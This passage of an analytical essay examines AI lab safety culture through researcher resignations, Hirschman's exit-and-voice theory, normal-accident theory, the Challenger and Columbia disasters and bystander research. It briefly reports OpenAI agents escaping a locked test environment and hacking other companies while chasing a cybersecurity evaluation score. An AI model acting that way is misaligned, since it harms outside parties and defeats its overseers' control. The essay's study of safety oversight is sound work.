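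Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a similar pattern at older companies, including Meta, Google and Twitter. They hired idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritized their work for a while, then cut their funding as executives lost interest. When some of these employees spoke out, the companies broke up their teams and announced that the teams' work was now everyone's responsibility.

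### What people said when they left

The best-known statement of this view is from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to the legal site Lawfare, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and struggling to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike knew first-hand whether his team had enough computing power, but he was inferring what the culture was like across the company, although his seniority made that inference well informed.

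Some evidence supports the narrower claim. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this research, over four years. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running summary on an online forum, cites a TechCrunch report in which someone on the team said that OpenAI often denied the team's requests. That person may have shared Leike's grievance, and a slow first year wouldn't strictly have broken a four-year promise. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its records.

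OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do". Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then signed a longer post, which a developers' forum reproduced as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They cited the work that went into releasing GPT-4 safely and a new framework for catastrophic risks, and said it was fine if safety requirements delayed future releases. Neither reply mentioned computing power.

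Lawfare concluded that the best explanation for the loss of the team was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, but that goes further than the evidence. OpenAI's leaders may have worried about catastrophe as much as before and still given the chips to ChatGPT because competition was growing and the company needed the revenue. The research would suffer either way, but replacing the leaders would help only if Lawfare is right.

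Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years. He had been advising its executives and board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", a line people often quote as an accusation. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being ready now is a different question from being on track. He said he had told them what the gaps were, but he did not list them publicly.

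Brundage's reasons for leaving were also milder than Leike's. He wanted to be more impartial and to be seen as impartial, and felt he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He also found the limits on what he could publish too tight, although he considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the company's policy. He blamed the tight limits partly on OpenAI's prominence, because many people now reviewed its research from many angles. In this case, success did help drive out someone who worked on safety. But Brundage thought most people who get the chance to work at OpenAI should take it, partly because everyone there helps to shape its culture.

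OpenAI offered to fund Brundage's next project and give it early access to models, without reviewing what the project published. He hadn't decided whether to accept. He also thanked Altman and others for comments on drafts of his resignation statement. Their comments may have made it more accurate, but a resignation statement is likely to be gentler if the chief executive has read a draft.

In February 2026 several people left the labs within a few days. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he said this was true of himself, of society and of the company, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example, but in a footnote he mentioned two internal documents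 in which he had written about those pressures, and said confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* (2026) took the letter to mean that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. Sharma didn't say that. He wrote that he had seen the difficulty "throughout" his two years there, which if anything suggests a constant problem, and he praised his colleagues' willingness to make hard decisions. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for Sharma's research, and that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The statement corrected some headlines but didn't address the pressures he described.

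Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay that DT Next republished, Hitzig said OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, which require clear labels and forbid advertisements from influencing ChatGPT's answers. But she feared that later ones wouldn't, because advertising revenue would give the company strong reasons to override them, as she thinks happened at Facebook. Her warning is a forecast based on incentives and history. Even her claim that OpenAI already tries to maximise daily users relies on press reports, not on anything she says she saw. OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment.

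Not everyone who left that month was protesting about safety. CNN could not establish why two of xAI's co-founders had quit within a day of each other, and Elon Musk said a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people".

The most widely read resignation came in September 2026 from Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

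Coxon was reporting what he had heard from colleagues, including fears that he said senior people voiced only in private. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to happen, since a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Neither company immediately answered a request for comment from the Associated Press. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

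Of these five people, only Leike publicly described a specific way a lab had already given safety work less than it needed. The others mostly described pressures or predicted their effects.

### How far to trust people who leave

People who leave contented rarely publish their reasons, so the public record over-represents people with a grievance. The press then selects which of the published accounts to cover. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had made roughly the same argument as Coxon at least four times since 2023. His posts drew over 100 million views, which is better evidence of the public mood than of how much he knew.

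Many of the people who left also have new employers. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever founded a competing start-up, Safe Superintelligence, as Fortune (2024) reports. Both companies gain if people think OpenAI is careless. This is a reason for some caution about their accounts, but someone who honestly thought OpenAI was careless would also look for a job at a lab that seemed safer.

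Former employees may also have seen only part of a lab's safety work. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, quotes a former OpenAI employee who found information about safety procedures "very siloed" and could not tell which promises the company had made or whether it had kept them. Such an employee could honestly report neglect without knowing that another team was fixing it, or could miss neglect elsewhere.

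Vague complaints are harder to interpret, because confidentiality agreements make them likely whether or not there is anything serious to hide. Platformer complained in June 2024 that OpenAI's critics had offered almost no details. The one specific complaint it found from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, was that some staff believed Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft flatly denied this, but later told The New York Times that it had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed them. The allegation was second-hand and short on detail, but it turned out to be largely right.

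Staff who stay at a lab are biased witnesses, because they have salaries, shares and friendships to protect and because people who are comfortable with how a lab behaves are more likely to stay. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents had a provision for cancelling a leaver's equity. Altman said the company had never used it, but the risk of losing equity could still have kept people quiet.

The most persuasive testimony therefore comes from people who speak against their own interests. Coxon left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which might gain from damage to Anthropic's reputation, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic also publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and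 said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees. Their posts are good evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, but much weaker evidence that the company's safety norms have declined.

### What Hirschman's theory predicts

If a lab really is getting worse, do departures speed up the decline? Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains how they could.

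Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though trucks competed with them for cargo. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the businesses angriest about the service, which would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. The railways' managers didn't much mind losing the revenue because the railways had government subsidies. Hirschman thought the same could happen to a public school if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

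The general theory goes like this:

1. An organisation's quality falls, and some people notice or mind more than others.
2. They can leave (exit) or try to change things (voice). Exit tells managers that something is wrong but not what, and it moves them only if they lose something they need.
3. If a better alternative exists, the people who care most about quality tend to take it first, even at some cost.
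4. Those people would also have been the most effective critics. Without them the pressure to improve weakens, quality falls further, and the next most demanding group leaves.
5. Loyalty slows this down. Loyal members stay longer and use voice, in what Hirschman, as quoted by Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2023), called the "reasoned expectation that improvement or reform can be achieved". Their complaints have most force when managers believe that even they might eventually go.

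If OpenAI's standards fall and its most worried researchers can move to a lab they consider safer, OpenAI will tend to lose its best internal critics. A famous lab with plenty of money and applicants can also quickly replace anyone who leaves, so it may hardly notice the loss.

Other parts of this view need extra assumptions. The theory assumes a decline in quality, so a wave of resignations can't prove that standards fell. The same people might resign because a lab's models had become more frightening, even if its standards had held steady. The theory also doesn't establish that growth or high pay lowers standards. That needs separate evidence, such as a finding that newer staff raise fewer safety objections than earlier recruits did.

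For departures to weaken safety norms, the people who left must also have been having some effect by speaking up. Leike seems to have pressed for computing power for months without getting enough. If so, OpenAI lost less when he left than his seniority suggests. Interconnects, by contrast, argues that staying is the more direct way to make leading models safer, because each new organisation takes longer to catch up, though those who stay must accept less influence than they once had.

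The biggest difficulty is that a researcher who quits a lab is still exposed to whatever its models do, whereas a business that switches to trucks no longer suffers from bad trains. Hirschman saw that cases like the researcher's can reverse his prediction. People may stay because they think things would be worse without them, and staying seems more important to them as things get worse.

His example was the officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. He drew on James Thomson, a former White House aide, who described how the government tamed its doubters by treating them as official dissenters. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew Moyers would object but not resign, so they could listen politely and carry on.

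The theory therefore predicts different outcomes for different labs. In 2024, worried OpenAI researchers could move to Anthropic, which many of them considered safer, and several did. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff mostly believe that every rival is worse, so those who care most about safety have a reason to stay. Coxon left the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). If he described his colleagues correctly, Anthropic still has plenty of people who hold its safety norms, but the race with other labs stops them from acting on those norms.

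## The view that competition and structure outweigh who is employed

If Coxon is right that Anthropic's staff understand the risks and race anyway, hiring more people like them won't help much. Some critics of the labs, and many sociologists who study accidents, go further and think that competition, investors' demands, the division of labour and the technology itself mostly determine how safe a company is, whoever works there.

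### How responsible people can make an irresponsible company

Financially, a company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a lab can release a model now, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, or delay it, with a 2% chance of going bankrupt. An investor who cares only about money loses the whole stake in either disaster, so they would prefer to release now. Nearly every employee would rather wait, but the company may release the model anyway.

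Employees could stop a release if they all refused to work on it, but one person who refuses only slows it down a little, probably loses the job, and is replaced by someone more willing. Many employees never face that choice, because an engineer who speeds up training may not see the results of a safety test two teams away. Managers can also weaken a team whose warnings they find inconvenient without firing anyone. According to Leike, his team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power for months before he resigned.

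All of this can happen without anyone planning it. Some lab employees doubt that it takes much pressure either, because most people anywhere treat their job as just a job and rarely argue with colleagues about whether their work could end the world. Other employees sincerely believe that the world is safer if their own company survives, because a less careful one would take its place. Staff at several labs apparently believe this, though only one lab can be the most careful.

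This argument shows only that a company of good people could behave badly. The example also leaves out that the investors and executives would die in the catastrophe too, which should give even selfish ones a reason to wait.

### Could one lab slow down alone?

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in summer 2026 for an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

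In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing wins the market if the rival slows down and avoids defeat if the rival races. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did. If the labs are really in this position, goodwill on both sides won't stop the race, and they need an outside authority that penalizes racing.

But the situation the petition describes seems closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. Many signatories would presumably rather see every lab slow down than see their own lab race ahead and win, so their best response to a rival that slows down is to slow down too. The outcome of such a game depends on what each side believes about the other, so it matters a great deal who runs the labs and whether they can check on each other.

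Some evidence also suggests that a lab can stop alone, at least for a while. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A temporary pause after a breach is probably much easier to defend to investors than an open-ended slowdown. Still, lab leaders have an interest in saying that they can't slow down alone, because it excuses them for not trying. Axios also reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording.

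### Normal accidents

Even without competitors, careful staff might be unable to prevent serious accidents with the technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, though they can be very rare.

Perrow's theory picks out systems with two features:

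- **Complex interaction.** The parts affect one another in ways that people can't foresee. As PSNet's *Normal Accidents* puts it, no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action.
- **Tight coupling.** Once a process starts, it has to finish within a certain time, so people have little chance to stop and think.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can usually fix a mistake before it spreads. In a nuclear plant, small failures can combine in unexpected ways and do serious damage before the operators understand them. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it look closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

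Perrow thought complex, tightly coupled systems make contradictory demands on the people who run them. Operators on the spot need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but they also need central control and drilled responses because it is tightly coupled. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

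AI labs only partly fit Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Their models are complex in his sense, but most of the work is loosely coupled, because a lab can stop a training run overnight or postpone a release by a month. The coupling is tighter when agents act on the internet faster than people can follow. OpenAI's July breach looks closest to a normal accident. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, which labs run partly to find out whether a model is dangerous.

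### Sagan's test with nuclear weapons

In *Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against high-reliability theory, which grew out of the research on aircraft carriers and similar organisations. The table summarises his comparison, which *High reliability organizations* (2019) also covers.

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
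|---|---|---|
| Can good management prevent serious accidents? | Yes | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| How does safety rank? | First | As one of several competing goals |
| Do backups help? | Yes | They often add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Does training help? | Yes, if it is constant | Only for dangers that someone has imagined |
| Do organisations learn from mistakes? | Yes | Poorly, because people avoid blame and distort reports |

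When Sagan searched formerly classified archives, he found a series of close calls involving the US nuclear arsenal. The arsenal should have been an easy case for high-reliability theory, because the military had money and strict discipline, everyone knew the stakes, and no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident.

One false alarm came during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

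Sagan also gives a chapter to a case that shows how a backup can create danger. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been watching the early-warning radar base there so that commanders could tell whether a sudden loss of contact with the base meant an attack or a broken line. If the plane had hit the base, they could have lost contact with both at once, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

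Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. I think it is good evidence that the arsenal was less safe than it looked, but weaker evidence that accidents are inevitable. None of the close calls led to a nuclear explosion, and the officer on the runway did what a high-reliability theorist would hope for. Perrow's theory also doesn't specify how often accidents should happen, so even a very long safe record can't refute it.

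### How NASA's engineers came to accept the damage

Perrow's theory is less useful for explaining accidents caused by a fault that people have known about for years, such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, built by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, the second as a backup for the first.

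The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned against launching in the cold. Most people concluded that managers had broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find the same, but changed her mind after reading the original documents.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test in which pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing. Thiokol's engineers didn't think this would matter much. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo to their superiors, but Thiokol apparently never received it. After that, each decision made the next one easier:

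- In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with an O-ring that hot gas had eroded by 0.053 inches. Nobody had expected any damage. Thiokol suspected holes in the protective putty, and most of the next few flights looked fine.
- In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived its own requirement for one. Many of the people involved still believed that the backup would nearly always work.
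- In February 1984 a flight came back with erosion in two joints. Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test. On the strength of that 0.005-inch margin, the problem was "not a constraint to future launches".
- In January 1985, after three freezing nights, soot got past the first ring in several joints. Engineers suspected the cold but had little data, and thought such weather unlikely to return.
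- In July 1985, after a backup ring had eroded, NASA put a formal constraint on launches. It then waived the constraint for each flight.

A safety check probably caused some of this damage. Engineers tested the seals by forcing air into the joint, and by 1984 they had raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger test seems to have blown more holes in the putty. The commission counted one damaged O-ring in the joints between booster segments during the first nine flights, but found such damage on more than half the missions after the pressure increase.

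Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". People analysed a warning sign and decided it was acceptable, and that decision became the starting point for judging the next one. By mid-1985 nearly every flight came back with some damage. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that the engineers found this reassuring because the joint was behaving as they had predicted. The Thiokol engineers who objected on the last night had themselves recommended flying on the earlier missions.

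### What people didn't know on the last night

The launch decision came out of a two-hour teleconference between 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. They had made their charts in a hurry and hadn't checked them together. Some of the charts undercut their argument, with data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and had run into problems at 75°F. Marshall's managers attacked the analysis, and according to Vaughan, all but two of the engineers agreed that it was flawed.

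Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk among themselves, and four of their managers reversed the recommendation. When they came back, a manager at Marshall asked whether anyone had anything more to say, and nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah didn't know that people at the other two sites had expected the launch to be cancelled. Marshall's most senior decision-maker had been making a list of people to call to stop it. The people at those sites didn't know that the engineers still objected.

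In *System Effects*, Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA had four levels of review before a launch, but the higher levels relied on analysis from the engineers and managers who had already accepted the damage. The internal safety office got its money and authority from the organisation it was meant to check, and NASA cut the office's staff while launching more often. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected too rarely.

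If Vaughan is right, neither reckless managers nor silenced engineers explain the disaster. The managers had cancelled launches before, and the engineers had approved the earlier flights. A lab that hires conscientious people could therefore make the same mistake, and teaching newcomers its norms well could make the problem worse. Vaughan describes newcomers who see a practice with fresh eyes and object to it, then go along once they learn that "this is the way we do it here". In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) found that "the cast of characters had changed" at NASA by the time the shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, but the organisational causes of the two disasters were much the same.

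I think Vaughan goes a little too far in clearing the individuals. She writes that managers followed every launch rule, but the commission found that the 1981 damage didn't come up at the top-level review for the next flight, and that Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system. She also argues that managers who thought the launch unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, but the forecast for then was 40 to 50°F, still below Thiokol's limit. The structure made silence likely, but one engineer who answered that last question might have stopped the launch, because Marshall was close to cancelling.

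### Why a company can't simply install a safety culture

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI. It draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey's (2009) warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to overrule a senior one. But whether the junior employee's objection holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a bigger one.

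People who hold this view doubt, for example, that a company gains much by appointing an official critic. In experiments, a devil's advocate has limited effect when the rest of the group knows the disagreement isn't sincere. So the two critics Kennedy appointed during the Cuban missile crisis may have helped less than his other changes to the procedure.

Kroll and colleagues prefer arrangements that bind a company in advance. Large technology companies often give an online service an "error budget", a fixed amount of failure they will tolerate. Once the service has used it up, engineers can hold back new features until the service becomes more reliable. Executives can usually overrule them, but companies deliberately make this difficult and require a written review.

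This works partly because an unreliable service costs the company money. Kroll and colleagues think only outside pressure, such as regulation, will constrain a company when safety conflicts with even its long-term interests. Anthropic's pledge to stop training if it lacked adequate safety measures conflicted with its interests in this way, and the company's decision to drop the pledge is roughly what they would have expected.

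### Structures still depend on people

One objection is that people build structures and can change them. Vaughan blames much of the *Challenger* disaster on senior officials who sold the shuttle to Congress as a service that would largely pay for itself, which tied NASA's funding to its launch schedule. If she is right, it matters a great deal who the executives and board members are, even if the choice of engineers matters less.

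Enforcing outside rules also depends on lab employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check the labs, with access to confidential records and staff interviews. It describes four levels of assurance, says the top two aren't yet feasible, and says auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Until those levels are feasible, an auditor partly relies on the company's own information, and a regulator may hear of a breach only if an employee feels safe enough to report it.

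Kroll and colleagues accept much of this. They write that meaningful self-regulation depends on experts being free to speak and act inside their organisations. They also point out that leading AI developers can choose where to work, and do move according to how seriously a company seems to take safety. So competition for staff can push a lab towards caution, against the pressure from competition for customers.

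### Do different labs behave alike?

If structure matters most, labs with different staff but the same incentives should behave alike. Anthropic and OpenAI do in some ways. In early 2026 both were recruiting more for sales than for any other kind of work, and both have called for a coordinated slowdown while continuing to build more powerful models. Their written promises differ much more, especially on protecting staff who speak up.

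Both comparisons are weak evidence, partly because companies' promises can differ more than their behaviour. Former OpenAI employees also founded Anthropic, and others have joined since, so the two companies may be alike because they have employed many of the same people. Google DeepMind would be a better comparison if it had the same incentives, but its parent company has a huge advertising business and doesn't need AI revenue to survive.

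A better test would be to compare how labs respond when a rival releases a stronger model. If Anthropic, which screens its staff for their commitment to safety, cuts its testing time as much as OpenAI does, that is strong evidence for this view. If Anthropic repeatedly maintains its testing time while OpenAI shortens its own, who a lab employs probably matters more than this view implies.

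## Does a small staff make dissent easier or harder?

How likely a lab's leaders are to hear about a danger depends partly on how many of the staff know about it.

A small staff makes dissent easier in some ways. When Anthropic had 85 employees, in early 2023, an engineer with a worry could probably take it straight to the chief executive. Colleagues who know each other well can tell a serious warning from a habitual grumble, and the only person testing for a danger can't assume that a colleague will report it. In Jeffrey LePine and Linn Van Dyne's 1998 study of 441 employees in 95 work groups, people in smaller groups tended to speak up more.

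A small group has fewer potential objectors, and they are easier to identify. In a team of three, an anonymous reporting channel offers little protection because the manager can guess who used it. Safety work may also depend on one or two people, in which case nobody else can tell when they have missed something, and much of their knowledge is lost when they leave.

### What a larger group adds

Suppose each person who knows of a problem has a 1% chance of speaking up, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of n people speaks up is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 18% for 20 people and 87% for 200. For the group of 20 to reach 87%, each member would have to be nearly ten times as likely to speak up.

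In this formula, n is the number of people who know of the problem, which can be far below the headcount. If a company of 5,000 tells only 20 people about a project, n is 20. One objection may also not be enough. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that a small number of committed employees can influence how a lab develops its models, but that possibly no single employee can stop a release.

The example's weakest assumption is that people decide independently whether to speak up. Lab staff often have similar training, read the same internal messages and hear the same reassurance from a manager. Suppose that half the time a shared belief, such as "that test always gives odd results", keeps everyone quiet, and that the rest of the time each person has a 2% chance of speaking up. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance that someone speaks up falls from 87% to 49% among 200 people,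 and only from 18% to 17% among 20. Hiring more people therefore protects a lab much less if they all think alike, which is a possible drawback of culture interviews like Anthropic's.

### Waiting for someone else to act

People may also stay quiet because they know that others have seen the same thing. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this with 72 students at New York University. They were responding to the murder of Kitty Genovese, which 38 New Yorkers had supposedly watched without helping. (Later researchers found that the newspaper story had exaggerated both the number of witnesses and their indifference.)

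Each student sat alone in a small room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until the sound cut off after about two minutes. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters varied how many other people the student thought were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

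| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Reported it before the sound cut off | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The numbers in the table give the victim about an 85% chance that at least one person helps, whether there are one, two or five bystanders. Darley and Latané give this chance as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is one person's chance of helping in a group of n bystanders. Most people quote the fall in P from 85% to 31%, but the extra bystanders almost exactly made up for it.

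But groups were slower to help. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had helped was about 50% with a lone bystander and zero with a group of five. When a lab is about to release a model, a late warning may be no more useful than no warning.

Many of the students who never came out had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. The researchers thought they were still trying to decide whether to help, rather than indifferent. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of other people had made no difference. If lab staff are equally unaware of the effect, a survey asking why they kept quiet would miss it.

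Labs might also worry that a safety team lets everyone else leave safety to the specialists. One version of the experiment comes close to testing this. Students who thought the other bystander was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward reported the seizure just as readily as the rest. But only five students were in this group, so this is very weak evidence.

The experiment leaves out most of what makes dissent hard at work. The students were strangers in an obvious emergency, and reporting it didn't threaten their careers. But lab staff can usually ask each other what they think, which the students couldn't. Outside experiments, larger groups seem to help more. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more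 likely when more people were present. These bystanders could see each other. The engineers on the last call before the *Challenger* launch were more like Darley and Latané's students, because they didn't know that people at the other sites had doubts too.

### How NASA cut its shuttle workforce

NASA's space shuttle workforce fell by 42% in the decade before the *Columbia* accident, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Foam from the fuel tank damaged one of *Columbia*'s wings during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board.

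The number of NASA's own employees on the programme fell faster, from 3,781 to 1,718. The programme had about seven contractors per NASA employee in 1993 and about nine by 2002. The shuttle staff at NASA's headquarters shrank from 120 people to 12.

NASA made these cuts because its budget stayed flat while its plans grew. It was building the International Space Station, and from 1994 the White House budget office made it cover the station's cost overruns from its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. Closing a space centre would have angered Congress, so managers cut jobs instead. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA at the time, favoured a management theory in which checks and balances were unnecessary and sometimes harmful. In 1994 he said people always warned that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety, and that he thought this was "a bunch of crap".

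In 1996 NASA handed most of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over management posts. NASA also dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. In November of that year, an advisory panel concluded that the changes hadn't created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that the programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. So the first favourable review after a staff cut may be weak evidence that the cut was safe.

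The safety staff also still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, as they had before *Challenger*. Congress's auditors had objected to this in 1990, but NASA never changed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff often accepted serious risks without any analysis to justify them, and stayed silent when they should have challenged the programme's managers. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this wasn't true in practice.

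Engineers studied the foam strike while *Columbia* was still in orbit. They had the right expertise, but their instructions were vague and they had little direct contact with the mission's managers, who turned down their request for pictures of the wing. The people who had noticed the problem couldn't get anyone with authority to act on it.

The cuts seem to have made an existing weakness worse by removing experienced people who could have questioned a contractor's analysis, but they don't explain the accident on their own. The commission on the *Challenger* disaster had found the same silent safety system in 1986, years before the cuts, and a staff of 17,462 is not small. The cuts also created uncertainty and tension among those who stayed, which a team that has always been small wouldn't necessarily feel.

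In 2002, a task force suggested a remedy that doesn't depend much on the number of staff. Launch approval would need three "keys", one of them held by an independent safety office, which could stop any launch by itself. With that authority, one stubborn person in the office can be enough to block a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board didn't think the plan was perfect, but agreed that an independent safety office should have the power to stop a flight.

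### Safety teams and secret projects at the labs

The smallest known safety team at a leading lab was at xAI. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* cites two people with knowledge of the company who said that, for most of 2025, two or three employees were responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

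OpenAI's long-term safety staff was also small. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had cut it from about 30 people to around 16. These counts come from insiders' memories and use different definitions, so they are precise enough to separate "a few" from "dozens" but not much finer differences.

People whose job is to find problems should be far more likely than 1% to report one. If each has a 30% chance, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three people will report a problem. Losing one of the three reduces that to 51%, whereas losing one person from a team of 30 would barely change the chance. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that those who left xAI included Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led both research and safety, who quit in February 2026. Combining the two roles is a bit like NASA's arrangement,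 since the head of research has a reason to want safety work not to slow the research down.

Silence doesn't seem to have been the main problem at xAI. The Washington Post reports that safety teams at X, the social network Musk also owns, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI's chatbot, Grok, later produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale.

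Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. If his allegation is true, it shows that a company may be able to silence a warning easily when few people are giving it.

Secrecy can turn a large lab into a collection of small groups. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting", under which staff working on its o1 model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for the project. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic also limits how many people know its most valuable training methods. Both companies have good reason to fear spies and rivals, and stolen models could themselves be dangerous, but each restriction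 also reduces the number of people who might notice that a project is unsafe.

No lab publishes how many people know about a typical secret project, so outsiders can't say how much this matters. A lab could reduce the problem without giving up much secrecy by clearing a few safety staff for every project, as long as they don't report to the project's manager.

### When AI does more of the work

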